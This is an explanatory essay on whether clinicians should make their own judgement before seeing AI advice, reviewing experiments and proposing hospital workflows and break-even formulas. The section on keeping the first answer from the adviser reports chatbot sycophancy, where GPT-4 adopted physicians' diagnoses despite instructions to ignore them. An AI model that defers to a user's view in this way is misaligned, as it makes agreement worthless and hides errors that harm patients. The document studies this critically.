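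When radiologists reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, those who had seen its advice first asked a colleague for a second opinion 11% of the time, and those who had judged first asked 6% of the time. For critical findings, the figures were 22% and 9%. These averages are uncertain because some radiologists never asked. Still, a hospital that wants a third person to review disagreements should probably have the software refer them automatically, since radiologists who have judged first may see little need to ask.

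Judge-first radiologists said the AI had been useful for 17% of the X-rays, compared with 36% in the advice-first group. The gap grew during the experiment, from less than 10 percentage points on the first five X-rays to about 30 on the last five. Judge-first radiologists were also less likely to feel that the AI had made them faster, rating it 2.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.2 in the advice-first group, although both groups had taken the same time. Fogliato and colleagues think radiologists find it tiring to reopen a case they have just finished. Those who feel this way may stop looking at the AI's answers, and their hospital would then be paying for a system that has almost no effect.

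The radiologists saw a single image of each dog, without its history, and knew that no animal's treatment depended on their readings. In clinical work they might take more care over a first reading, or over a disagreement with the AI.

### Physicians who reasoned aloud

Other doctors have done much better by judging first. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, Yin, Ngiam and colleagues (2025) had physicians diagnose cases while thinking aloud. Some received the AI's advice after making an initial diagnosis, some received it together with the clinical information, and a control group had no AI. Those who judged first were the most accurate, and the control group was the least accurate. Calibration, or how well confidence matches accuracy, followed the same order.

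The recordings of the physicians' reasoning help explain this. Those who judged first reviewed the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the reasons the AI gave. They were better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, and they benefited more from good advice that contradicted their first diagnosis. The veterinary radiologists showed neither advantage. If the result holds up elsewhere, it is the best argument for a judge-first rule, because it means people can resist bad advice without losing the benefit of good advice.

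The experiment has several limitations. Its ranking of three conditions doesn't show how many more correct diagnoses a hospital would make. Physicians in every condition had to think aloud, which may have made them more careful in making the first diagnosis and reading the advice than they would be on a busy ward. The AI is also old. Yin, Ngiam and Teo had already announced an experiment of this kind, with a "novel AI-based diagnostic algorithm", in *Work Design in Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020), so the system predates chatbots in medicine.

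*The Devil's Advocate*, a seminar abstract from the business school of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, describes an experiment in which the better order depended on the case. Thirty experienced physiatrists (doctors of rehabilitation medicine) diagnosed swallowing disorders from videos, each working in both orders. Judging first helped them reflect on cases of medium difficulty but could make them less accurate on difficult ones. The proposed reason is that senior experts may resist advice that openly contradicts a diagnosis they have already made, because it threatens their standing. Seeing the advice with the case provoked less resistance but risked uncritical acceptance in simpler cases.

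This would be a problem for a hospital, because a second opinion should help most in difficult cases. It also doesn't fit well with the results from the dogs' X-rays, where how often radiologists revised their judgement after disagreeing with the AI had no detectable connection with how difficult or critical the finding was. But there were only 70 revisions, so a connection would have been hard to detect.

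### A trial with a language model

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested both orders with a chatbot. They recruited 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, in the winter of 2024–25. The chatbot was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, with long instructions for discussing diagnoses.

The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. Two other physicians marked each answer out of 19 without knowing which group it came from.

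In the advice-first group, 27 physicians gave the case to the AI and read its analysis before answering. In the judge-first group, 43 physicians first answered using ordinary resources such as Google or PubMed. They then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, read its response, and kept or revised their answers. The judge-first group also saw straight away a table that compared the AI's analysis with the physician's and criticised each diagnosis. The advice-first group could ask for this table, so the groups differed slightly in more than order.

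Before seeing the AI's response, the judge-first physicians averaged 75%. Their final answers averaged 82%, the advice-first group's 85%, and the AI's 87%. The three-point gap between the two groups could be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of judging first to 7.6 points in favour of seeing advice first). Everett and colleagues had enough physicians to detect a ten-point gap, but not one this small.

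The group that saw the advice first scored 8.9% higher (confidence interval 1.1% to 16%) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would affect a patient. The trial found no difference in how well the two groups set out the evidence. Everett and colleagues call the trial exploratory, and this is one result among several, so it is a reason to be cautious about a judge-first rule but does not prove that the rule does harm.

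Unlike the veterinary radiologists, these physicians were ready to change their minds. After the judge-first group had read the AI's response, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Fourteen physicians in this group asked the AI nothing beyond what the procedure required, and all of them still changed something. In the advice-first group, 96% said they would use the system in their daily work, as did 95% of the judge-first group, though people who volunteer for a study of AI probably view it favourably.

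A first judgement can also change the advice. The judge-first physicians typed their diagnoses into the chatbot, which was instructed to disregard them, but the diagnoses still influenced its answers. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases from each group. The AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of the judge-first cases and 3% of the advice-first cases. For next steps, the overlap was complete in 52% of the judge-first cases and 24% of the advice-first cases.

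Chatbots tend to agree with their users, which is known as sycophancy, so a doctor can't treat the AI's agreement as independent support once the AI has read her answer. Sycophancy may also explain part of the advice-first group's lead, since that group received an analysis that no physician had influenced. To avoid this problem, the software can have the AI finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's judgement, and only then compare the two.

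The judge-first order took somewhat longer in this trial, an average of 688 seconds per case against 631, but the difference could be due to chance. Six physicians in the judge-first group had not followed the procedure, for example by pasting in the case without their answers. Excluding them raised the group's average to 723 seconds and made the difference statistically significant. This larger difference, about a minute and a half on a ten-minute case, is probably the better estimate of how much time the step adds when people carry it out, although removing people from only one group makes the comparison less reliable.

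### Predicting who will be arrested again

Experiments on risk prediction are older and used simpler algorithms. Green and Chen (2019) had lay people make predictions with advice from an algorithm. According to Fogliato and colleagues, requiring people to make a prediction before they saw the advice improved performance marginally.

Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) asked people recruited online to read a defendant's profile, with details such as the current charge and criminal history, then estimate the probability that the defendant would be arrested again and give a yes/no prediction. Some participants saw the algorithm's recommendation with the profile. Others made their own prediction first and could revise it after seeing the recommendation. The researchers found no clear difference between the two orders in accuracy or in either kind of error.

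Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalysed the same data and found a difference that the accuracy figures did not show. Their method compares real people with an ideal decision maker, who looks at the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and picks whichever answer is more likely to be right. A person can fall short of this ideal by accepting the AI's answer too often or too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, or by accepting it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss.

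To see how the two losses add up, suppose a radiologist and an AI agree on 70 of 100 scans and are right on 68 of those. Of the 30 scans on which they disagree, 20 are sharp and 10 are blurred. The AI is right on 18 of the sharp scans and the radiologist on the other 2, while the radiologist is right on 8 of the blurred scans and the AI on the other 2. Always following the AI gives 88 correct reports. The ideal decision maker follows the AI on sharp scans and the radiologist on blurred ones, which gives 94.

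Now suppose the radiologist accepts the AI's answer on 15 of the 30 scans, when the ideal number is 20. If all 15 were sharp scans, she would average 90 correct reports, four fewer than the ideal 94. Those four are her reliance loss. If she instead ignores sharpness and accepts the AI's answer on half of each kind of scan, she averages 83, and the seven additional lost reports are her discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues express both losses as a share of the most that combining the two answers could add, which here is six reports (94 minus 88).

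In the re-arrest experiment, people who judged first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss than people who saw the recommendation with the profile. Both results held for the probability estimates and the yes/no predictions. Judging first therefore brought people closer to following the algorithm as often as they should, but didn't help them choose when to follow it. This agrees with the results for the dogs' X-rays and conflicts with what Yin and colleagues found.

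The reanalysis has two weak points. The method requires each person's unaided answer, but people who saw the recommendation with the profile never recorded one, so it has to be estimated. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that a choice between two answers poorly describes a task in which people can settle on a number in between, as they can with probabilities.

The larger the reliance loss, the more a hospital should care about it. In another experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people answered questions from a law-school admission test with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. They followed the AI too often, but lost very little by doing so. Nearly all of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Judging first would have barely helped them if it only changed how often they followed the AI.

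### An AI summary before or after the evidence

Judge-first experiments usually make two changes together, having people both study the case and record an answer before the advice arrives. An experiment on shopping helps to separate the two. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, asked 278 Americans to rate four products, such as a camera and a dog leash, that a friend wanted them to buy. Everyone rated each product from its description, then again after reading an AI summary of customer reviews and again after reading four actual reviews. Half saw the summary before the reviews and half saw it after.

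The researchers took Amazon's summaries from the spring of 2025 and wrote a favourable and an unfavourable version of each. A favourable or unfavourable summary moved people's opinion of a product in the same direction by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, and by about 0.4 points when it came after. The reviews had about the same influence whether they came first or second.

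Everyone had recorded a rating before the summary appeared, so recording alone can't explain why the summary moved some people more than others. They differed in how much they had read, and the people it moved most had seen only a product description. If the same is true of scans, a radiologist who types a first judgement after a quick glance will be about as easy to sway as one who has typed nothing, and the value of the rule will depend on how carefully she looks before typing. But opinions about a dog leash have no right answer, so the experiment can't show that less influence is better.

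The study gives a reason to distrust what people say about how much they relied on AI. In about 28% of cases, participants ranked the reviews as more helpful than the AI summary even though the summary had changed their rating more. A hospital that asked its radiologists whether the AI had influenced them could easily get the wrong answer.

### Why the results differ

The table sorts the experiments by which order gave more accurate final answers. It includes the two by Agudo and colleagues on fictional criminal cases.

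| More accurate order | Experiment | People | Adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge-first | Yin and colleagues | Physicians | Diagnostic algorithm from about 2020 |
| Judge-first, marginally | Green and Chen | Lay people | Risk algorithm from 2019 or earlier |
| Judge-first on medium cases, advice-first on difficult ones | *The Devil's Advocate* | 30 physiatrists | AI for swallowing disorders |
| No detectable difference | Fogliato and colleagues | 19 veterinary radiologists | Neural networks from 2021, 94% accurate |
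| No detectable difference | Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton | Lay people | Risk algorithm from 2021 or earlier |
| No detectable difference when advice was wrong | Agudo and colleagues | Lay people | Fictitious AI, wrong in a third of cases |
| No detectable difference overall, advice-first on diagnosis and next steps | Everett and colleagues | 70 physicians | GPT-4 from 2023, scoring 87% |

Expertise doesn't explain why the results differ. Physicians did best by judging first in one experiment and somewhat better by seeing advice first in another, while the experiments with lay people found either a marginal gain or no difference. In the trial with GPT-4, adjusting for the physicians' years of experience did not change the result. Seniority may still matter, as *The Devil's Advocate* proposes, by making contradiction harder to accept, though that would be due more to pride than to skill.

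The accuracy of the AI explains the results better. In both experiments where the AI clearly outperformed the people using it, the one on dogs' X-rays and the trial with GPT-4, the group that saw the advice first did slightly better. One would expect this if judging first mainly makes people follow the AI less.

The share of wrong advice matters for the same reason. In the study of dogs' X-rays, seeing the advice first raised accuracy by about two points when the AI was right and lowered it by about four when the AI was wrong. At those rates, seeing the advice first gives better accuracy overall if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. That threshold is too imprecise to use, but it shows why an experiment that includes many AI errors will tend to favour judging first, and why its result may not apply to a hospital whose AI seldom errs. Buçinca and colleagues' finding that people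 who judged first relied less on wrong advice is consistent with this, but it doesn't by itself show that they were more accurate across all the advice they received.

None of this explains why the physicians in Yin and colleagues' experiment became better at telling good advice from bad. The type of answer is probably not the reason, because Guo and colleagues found the same pattern for probabilities as for yes/no predictions. What people received after judging is a more promising explanation. The veterinary radiologists got a triangle and a percentage, with no explanation of why the AI saw a finding that they had not. Yin and colleagues' physicians could follow the AI's reasoning, and the physicians using GPT-4 could read a criticism of their diagnoses. In the classroom, too, the value of a first attempt depended heavily on the help that followed.

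That would explain why the physicians used the advice and the radiologists mostly didn't. It can't fully explain which order works better, because the physicians who saw GPT-4's reasoning before answering did at least as well as those who saw it afterwards. The physicians also differed from the radiologists in their patients, tasks and time for each decision. To find out whether reasons make the difference, an experiment would have to give the same doctors advice with and without reasons, in both orders.

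## Choosing when and how to ask for the first judgement

A hospital that wants its radiologists to judge first still has to choose whether to ask for a first judgement on every scan or only on some, and whether to require one or let the radiologist decide when she wants advice. It also has to choose whether to show her the AI's answer every time or only when it differs from hers. Someone must then decide what goes in the report when the two answers differ.

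### Deciding first, waiting or asking for advice

The meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues compared three forcing steps (deciding first, waiting, or pressing a button) with ordinary designs, which showed people the AI's suggestions and reasons at once. One ordinary design also showed the AI's confidence whenever it was low. Other participants had no AI.

The 199 participants answered twelve scored questions under each design they tried, and the AI was wrong on three of them. In those cases it missed the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and suggested replacing the next highest, which was already low in carbohydrates. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove, and how often they also picked the best replacement.

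| | No AI | Explained advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All questions:** right ingredient removed | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| **AI wrong:** right ingredient removed | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| AI's wrong ingredient removed | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people with a forcing step still did much worse than people without any AI.

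Forcing also did not raise accuracy overall. When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing step removed the right ingredient 19 percentage points more often. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, this alone should have raised their overall score by almost five points, but it rose by only one. The averages imply that they did about five points worse when the AI was right (roughly 67% against 72%). They followed the AI less often whether it was right or wrong, much like the veterinary radiologists who judged first.

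These figures combine the three forcing designs. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three and gave no separate results for people who decided first. The experiment therefore supports making people think before they accept advice, but it can't show that recording an answer works better than a delay. The researchers expected people to form their own answer while they waited. If they did, the delay also produced a first judgement, though an unrecorded one.

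People rated the forcing designs as more complex than ordinary advice (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). They also rated them slightly lower for trust and for how much they would like to use them, but these differences could be due to chance. Across all the designs, people resisted wrong advice best when using the designs they trusted and liked least.

### Who benefits from being made to think

Buçinca and colleagues also asked whether forcing helps some people more than others. They used four questions to measure participants' "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split the participants at the median.

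When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people with a high need for cognition. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mostly benefits people who already like to think, and so could widen the gap between them and everyone else.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the researchers tested each half separately, and a significant result in one half but not the other doesn't show that the two halves differ. On the simpler measure, whether people removed the right ingredient, both halves improved significantly and by similar amounts (21 and 17 points). The people who enjoy thinking had more room to improve, because they had followed the AI to the wrong ingredient more often under ordinary advice (77% against 50%).

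The same people liked the forcing designs less. Their trust in the AI fell from 3.89 to 3.56 and their willingness to use the system from 3.75 to 3.44, while the other half's ratings hardly changed. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people less inclined to think hard might therefore accept, and benefit from, stricter steps. They did not test this, and a hospital would have trouble explaining to its radiologists why some of them face stricter steps than others.

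Later work suggests that what people are asked to do in a forcing step matters too. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people use AI for writing tasks. Before drafting a text, the AI produced a plan of the steps it would take. One group had to identify assumptions behind the plan, and another had to work out how the result would change if a key step changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

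Looking for assumptions reduced over-reliance the most without adding to people's mental effort, though people thought the question about changing a step was more helpful. Combining the two exercises may have been ineffective or even harmful. The experiment doesn't test a first judgement, because nobody had to write their own plan first, but it offers an alternative for long documents, where writing one's own version before seeing the AI's would use up most of the time the AI was meant to save.

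### Every case or selected cases

A first judgement takes effort on every case but can change the outcome of only a few. Buçinca and colleagues therefore propose using forcing steps only where they are likely to improve the decision, taking into account how unsure the AI is. If the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, the hospital could require a first judgement only on scans where its confidence is low.

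The closest test of this idea gave people extra time instead of asking for a first judgement. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had people predict whether a student would pass a class, using details such as past failures and absences. The AI's prediction was on the screen from the start. The researchers thought that people who see a prediction first stay too close to it because adjusting takes time and effort.

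In their first experiment, 47 people had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds to judge each student. The researchers sometimes reversed a correct prediction before showing it. More time evidently helped people reject these false predictions. They disagreed with them 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25.

The second experiment gave some of its 479 participants more time when the AI's confidence was low. The AI was right on 60% of the 40 students and had less information than the participants, so they could sometimes correct it. One group had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. A second group had the same times and also saw whether confidence was low or high. Two more groups had the same average time, one with 17.5 seconds for every student and the other with long and short times assigned at random. A fifth group worked without the AI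 and had 25 seconds for each student.

Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in all five groups. The policy made a difference only when the AI was both unsure and wrong. In those cases, people who had extra time and saw the confidence label were right 43.8% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% in the other groups with AI. Extra time without the label did not help. No group saw the label without getting the extra time, so the label alone might have produced the whole improvement.

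The results from the group without AI are a better argument for a selective first judgement. On the same cases, where the AI was unsure and wrong, these people were right 61.8% of the time. People who had the same amount of time but could see the AI's prediction were right only 37.5% of the time, or 43.8% with the label. The label and the extra time did not fully offset the effect of seeing the wrong prediction. Rastogi and colleagues did not test hiding the prediction until people had answered. Doing so might have produced more correct first judgements, but people might still have abandoned them once they saw the prediction.

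Asking for a first judgement only when the AI's confidence is low misses the errors it makes with high confidence. In this experiment, the AI was right about 14 of the 20 high-confidence students and 10 of the 20 low-confidence ones, so the rule would have covered 10 of its 16 errors. Missing the other six would have mattered little, because people working alone were right about those students only 29.8% of the time. But a radiologist may well be able to spot a confident error, such as one caused by a badly positioned scan, and the same rule would then do more harm.

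Selecting some cases can also change how people treat the others. People who got extra time when the AI was uncertain, but weren't told why, agreed with its high-confidence predictions less often than people whose time didn't depend on its confidence (84% against 88%). Rastogi and colleagues suspect that the long pauses made the AI seem worse than it was. A hospital that asks for a first judgement on some scans should therefore tell its radiologists how the software chooses them.

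Cases where an AI's confidence is low are often hard for people too, and in the experiment on swallowing disorders, judging first could make experienced doctors less accurate on difficult cases. If the same happened in radiology, a rule requiring a first judgement on low-confidence scans would apply where judging first does the most harm. The hospital should compare final reports on these scans with and without the rule before adopting it.

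### Required or on request

Software can also show the case without advice and let users decide whether to press a button for the AI's answer. One argument for this is that people may resist unsolicited advice when it contradicts their initial idea, for which Buçinca and colleagues cite Fitzsimons and Lehmann (2004). Someone who has asked for advice has less reason to resent it. But users have to recognise when they need advice, and those who are confidently wrong will not ask.

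Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested advice on request in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, using a task like checking a passport. Participants decided whether two photographs of faces showed the same person. The AI, a face-recognition neural network, was right on 92.5% of the pairs. Participants knew that it could make mistakes but not how often. The best-performing tenth of participants earned a bonus.

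In the first experiment, 80 people judged 160 pairs. The AI's verdict appeared with the faces for half of the pairs. For the other half, people could ask to see it, and they did so on only 26.5% of those pairs. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly. When the AI was right, people did slightly better if its verdict was always on the screen. When it was wrong, they did somewhat better if they had to ask, but that difference could be due to chance.

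People who asked for the AI's verdict followed it more often than people who saw it automatically, whether it was right or wrong. Kokje and colleagues think participants asked because they were undecided, and then had little basis for disagreeing. On the pairs where participants didn't ask, they avoided more of the AI's mistakes but also missed the benefit of its correct answers. Participants chose when to ask, so the pairs they asked about may also have differed in difficulty from the pairs they didn't.

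A request for more information, by contrast, seems to be a sign that someone already doubts the verdict. In a second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict. For half of the pairs they also saw a score for how similar the two faces were, and for the other half they could ask for the score. They asked on 12% of the pairs when the verdict was right and 20% when it was wrong, so they had some sense of which verdicts to doubt. But when they asked for the score, they were less likely to accept the verdict than when they saw the score automatically, and they did worse if the verdict was right. The score apparently did little to change their minds when they were already sceptical.

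Kokje and colleagues report an opposite result from Papenkordt (2024), in which explanations on request made people follow the AI more. The results may differ because Papenkordt's explanations gave reasons for the advice, while the similarity score was a single number.

Giving advice only on request makes sense when people are about as accurate as the AI and can tell when they are unsure. If the AI is more accurate, this leaves people to make too many decisions alone. In the face-matching study, participants decided alone on nearly three quarters of the pairs, although the AI was better at the task.

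A hospital could instead always show the advice and make the first judgement optional. None of these experiments tested that arrangement, but radiologists in a hurry would probably skip the first judgement, and they are also the most likely to accept the AI's answer without looking closely.

### Showing advice only when it disagrees

Once the software has the radiologist's first judgement, it can compare it with the AI's answer and show the advice only if the two differ. Kokje and colleagues tried this in their last experiment, in which 86 people each judged 40 pairs of faces without AI, 40 with the AI's verdict shown alongside, and 40 where they gave an answer, saw the verdict only if it contradicted them, and then answered again.

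Final accuracy was 93.17% when advice appeared only on disagreement and, based on the published error rates, 92.3% when advice appeared with the faces. The difference was not statistically significant, but both arrangements gave significantly better results than working without AI. The table converts the reported percentages into errors per 1,000 pairs.

| Errors per 1,000 pairs | Advice shown with the faces | Advice shown only on disagreement |
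|---|---|---|
| AI right, person rejected its answer | 56 | 40 |
| AI wrong, person accepted its answer | 21 | 9 |
| AI wrong, person had already made the same error and saw no advice | – | 19 |
| All errors | 77 | 68 |

According to the paper's abstract, delaying advice can reduce over-reliance "at the cost of underreliance on correct advice". The abstract and the table use different totals for rejections, so this can be true even though people in the table rejected fewer correct answers when they saw advice only if it differed from their own answer (40 against 56).

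The AI was right on 925 of every 1,000 pairs. When people always saw its verdict, they rejected 56 of the 925 correct ones, or 6%. When they saw it only if they disagreed, they saw just 98 correct verdicts, all on pairs they had initially got wrong, and rejected 40 of them, or 41%. People already agreed with most of the correct verdicts, which made those easy to accept, and the 41% leaves them out. As a share of all 925 pairs, rejections fell from 6% to 4%.

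Accuracy depends on the second way of counting, so under-reliance did not increase in this experiment. The warning applies better to advice on request, where people lost some of the benefit of correct advice by never asking for it. It also fits the finding that people who saw only advice that contradicted them were reluctant to change their answers. Those who did change a wrong answer to the right one were no more confident than people who ended up wrong.

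Even so, they chose quite well when to change their judgements. When they disagreed with the AI, they accepted its verdict in 58 of the 98 cases where it was right and in only 9 of the 56 where it was wrong. This raised their accuracy from 88.3% on their first judgements to slightly above the AI's own 92.5%, though their lead over the AI was too small to show that the arrangement reliably beats it.

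The face-matchers changed their minds in 44% of disagreements, whereas the veterinary radiologists who judged first did in 5%. One possible reason is that the face-matching software required a second answer after every contradiction, while the radiologists could glance at the AI's findings and move on. Another is that the face-matchers had less expertise to defend. Contradictions occurred on only about 15% of the pairs, so requiring a second answer each time added little work.

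The arrangement doesn't help when the person and the AI make the same mistake, as they did on 19 of every 1,000 pairs. No advice appeared on those pairs, so nothing prompted participants to look again. The absence of advice may even have reassured them, because they knew that the AI's verdict would appear if it disagreed with them.

When the AI was wrong, people made significantly more errors under this arrangement than when its verdict was always visible (28 against 21 per 1,000). Kokje and colleagues attribute this to the blind spot, and point out that the result reverses when the shared mistakes are excluded. But excluding them removes the pairs people found hardest from only one side of the comparison. Showing the AI's verdict on those pairs would hardly have helped, since it would have confirmed the mistake.

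When a radiologist and an AI make the same error, the AI can't correct it, whether or not it shows that it agrees. The hospital has to find such errors another way, for example by sending a random sample of agreed cases to a second radiologist. The sample should be larger if the radiologists and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, because more of their agreements will be wrong.

### Keeping the first answer from the adviser

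Comparing two answers is informative only if neither has influenced the other. When the person judges first, the AI can't influence that judgement, but the judgement can still influence a chatbot that reads it. This happened in the trial with GPT-4, even though the model was told to disregard the physicians' diagnoses. An AI that receives only the scan, and not the radiologist's answer, avoids this problem.

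If Reif and colleagues are right that thinking about a question makes people more likely to tell an adviser their view, asking for a first judgement could lead more people to do so. A radiologist who has just concluded that a shadow is pneumonia may ask the chatbot "Does this look like pneumonia?" instead of "What does this scan show?" Her question then gives the chatbot her view, even if the software never passed on the judgement she recorded.

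The damage is easy to underestimate because an AI that defers to its user looks like one that agrees. Consider again the radiologist who is right in 75 of 100 cases and the AI that is right in 90, with independent errors. They agree on 70 cases, and 96% of those shared answers are correct. Now suppose the AI reads her answer first and adopts it in a third of the 30 cases where they would otherwise disagree, regardless of who is right. They then agree on 80 cases, but only 87.5% of those shared answers (70 of 80) are correct.

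In 7.5 of the ten cases where the AI changed its answer to match the radiologist's, it would otherwise have been right. In those cases, it supported the radiologist's error instead of warning about it. Agreement therefore becomes less trustworthy as it becomes more frequent, and software that shows advice only when the AI disagrees would hide these errors completely.

It is safest to keep the first judgement in a separate field that the AI can't read, and to have the software send the case in fixed wording that mentions no diagnosis. If the software also saves the AI's first answer, a radiologist who argues with the AI until its answer changes can still see the one it gave before she told it her opinion.

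Other models may adopt a user's wrong diagnosis more or less often than GPT-4 does, so a hospital should test its own system on old scans with known diagnoses. It should submit each scan once without an opinion and once with a plausible wrong diagnosis in the request, then count how often the AI switches to the wrong diagnosis. It should repeat the test when the supplier updates the model.

### Who combines the two answers

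In most experiments so far, the person who made the first judgement also decided what to do about the AI's answer. This is convenient, but it gives the final say to someone who already has an answer to defend. The alternatives are to combine the two answers by a formula or to have someone else decide.

Formulas that combine a person's judgement with an AI's can work very well. Kokje and colleagues cite a study by Phillips and colleagues (2018) in which combining the judgements of one professional face examiner and an algorithm gave perfect accuracy. More elaborate methods use past cases to set how much weight to give the person and the AI, so they need a record of both and may have to be adjusted when either changes. A hospital may also need a person to take responsibility for each report.

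Bringing in someone else needs no such record. *Beyond AI advice* calls its version the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI first judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without seeing any advice, and that judgement is final. Agudo and colleagues recommended a similar procedure after their experiments with simulated criminal cases.

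*Beyond AI advice* tests the method on ten existing datasets, which contain over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks include diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths in the bowel, spotting faked videos and predicting re-arrest. The researchers simulated the procedure rather than running it live. They paired every person with every other person who had judged the same case, and used the answers both had given without AI to work out what each pair would have decided together with the AI. They then compared the results with the recorded decisions of people who had received the AI's advice.

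Independent combination was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. Across all ten together, the advantage was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27).

The advantage came from how the two methods handled disagreements, which arose in about a third of cases. When the AI was right and a person had initially disagreed, the person accepted its advice 34% of the time, while a second person who had seen neither answer sided with the AI in 71% of such cases. The second person did worse when the AI was wrong, rejecting its answer in 47% of disagreements, compared with 80% for people defending their own answer.

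In every 100 cases, the AI disagreed with the first person in about 34, and it was right in 21 of those and wrong in 13. At the rates above, people who settled their own disagreements got between 17 and 18 of the 34 right. Second people got 21 right, so averaged over the datasets they did about as well as if they had always followthe AI. They did better than the AI in some datasets and worse in others, so a hospital can't assume that the additional reading will improve on the AI's accuracy.

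A short formula shows when it would. Let h be the first person's accuracy, a the AI's and t the second person's accuracy on disputed cases. If the errors of the first person and the AI are independent, they are both right in a share h × a of cases. If they disagree in a share d, the method's accuracy is

h × a + d × t

The AI alone would also be right in every case where both are right, and in the disagreements where it is right. So the method beats the AI only if the second person is right in more of the disagreements than the AI.

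This explains why the method failed on the only task where it did, which was telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Unaided, people were right 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87% of the time. They disagreed with it on about half of the reviews, and the second person settled those by little more than guessing. The formula gives an accuracy of about 70%, far below the 87% people would have reached by accepting the AI's answers.

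Independent combination still beat plain advice on the hotel reviews, because people used too little of that advice as well. It did worse than advice that came with explanations or a statement of the AI's accuracy. *Beyond AI advice* makes 16 comparisons between independent combination and explained advice, using four of the datasets. Independent combination did better in eleven, about equally well in two and worse in three, all on hotel reviews.

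The count of eleven is a little high because it includes three comparisons, also on hotel reviews, in which people saw only an explanation, such as highlighted words, and not the AI's answer. They therefore had no advice to follow. The result for experienced dermatologists is more relevant to a hospital. Explanations did not make them more accurate than plain advice did, and independent combination would have been about three percentage points more accurate than either.

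The method's main drawback is that it needs more human judgements. The two answers differed in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and each disagreement needed a second person. If the answers differ in a third of cases and accuracy rises by 4.45 points, the hospital needs about seven extra readings for each extra correct decision. The comparison also somewhat favours the method, because people who received advice had no colleague to consult. A fairer test would give both arrangements the same amount of human time.

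The hospital can get more from the additional readings by choosing the second person carefully. In five of the datasets, the researchers could divide people into low, middle and high performers. When a high performer settled the disagreements, independent combination beat AI advice by 17 points if the first person was a low performer, 9.7 if they were a middle performer and 5.6 if they were another high performer. When a low performer settled the disagreements, it did one to three points worse than advice. A department with only a few excellent radiologists should therefore have them settle disagreements and leave the first reading to their colleagues.

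Unlike the people in these datasets, a second radiologist who receives only disputed scans will realise that each one is disputed, even if the software hides both answers. That could make her more careful, or quicker to see a tumour where there is none. The software should at least hide which answer came from the AI, since she would otherwise be taking advice herself and might give it too much or too little weight.

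A small clinic may have nobody to act as the second person, so its radiologist will have to settle her own disagreements with the AI. The face-matching experiment suggests that it's reasonable to interrupt her only when the answers differ, and to have her make a fresh decision each time. She could return to the disputed scans later in the day, when she may be less attached to her first answer, but none of these studies tested whether such a delay helps.

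## Calculating and testing whether the first judgement pays

A hospital can use the AI's accuracy and the results of an experiment that varied whether people judged before or after seeing the AI's advice to roughly estimate whether a compulsory first judgement is worth the time. It can then improve the estimate with its own test.

### The break-even accuracy

Suppose that judging first, compared with seeing the advice first, makes final reports W percentage points more accurate on scans where the AI is wrong and C points less accurate on scans where it is right. If the AI is right on a share p of the scans, the overall change in accuracy is

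(1 − p) × W − p × C

This is positive only when p is below the break-even accuracy, which is

W / (W + C)

If W and C are equal, the break-even accuracy is 50%. A hospital's AI will usually be right far more often than that, so the gain on wrong advice has to be much larger than the loss on right advice. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the gain has to be more than nine times the loss, because there are nine scans with right advice for every scan with wrong advice.

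The experiment on dogs' X-rays gives figures for both W and C. For the findings on which Fogliato and colleagues expected experts to disagree least, accuracy when the AI was wrong was 66% with judging first and 62% without it. When the AI was right, accuracy was 94% with judging first and 96% without it. So W is 4 percentage points, C is 2 and the break-even accuracy is 67%. The table applies these values to AIs of different accuracy.

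| AI's accuracy | Change in overall accuracy from judging first (points) | Weight an error on wrong advice needs for judging first to break even (other errors count 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +1.0 | 0.5 |
| 67% | 0 | 1 |
| 80% | −0.8 | 2 |
| 90% | −1.4 | 4.5 |
| 94% | −1.6 | 7.8 |
| 99% | −1.9 | 49.5 |

The AI in that experiment was 94% accurate across all findings. If it was equally accurate on this subset, judging first lost about 1.6 points. That result would reverse only if an error made when the advice was wrong counted at least about 7.8 times as much as an error made when the advice was right. Both kinds of error do the patient the same harm, so a hospital would need a special reason to weight them so differently, such as an AI that tends to be wrong about the most dangerous conditions.

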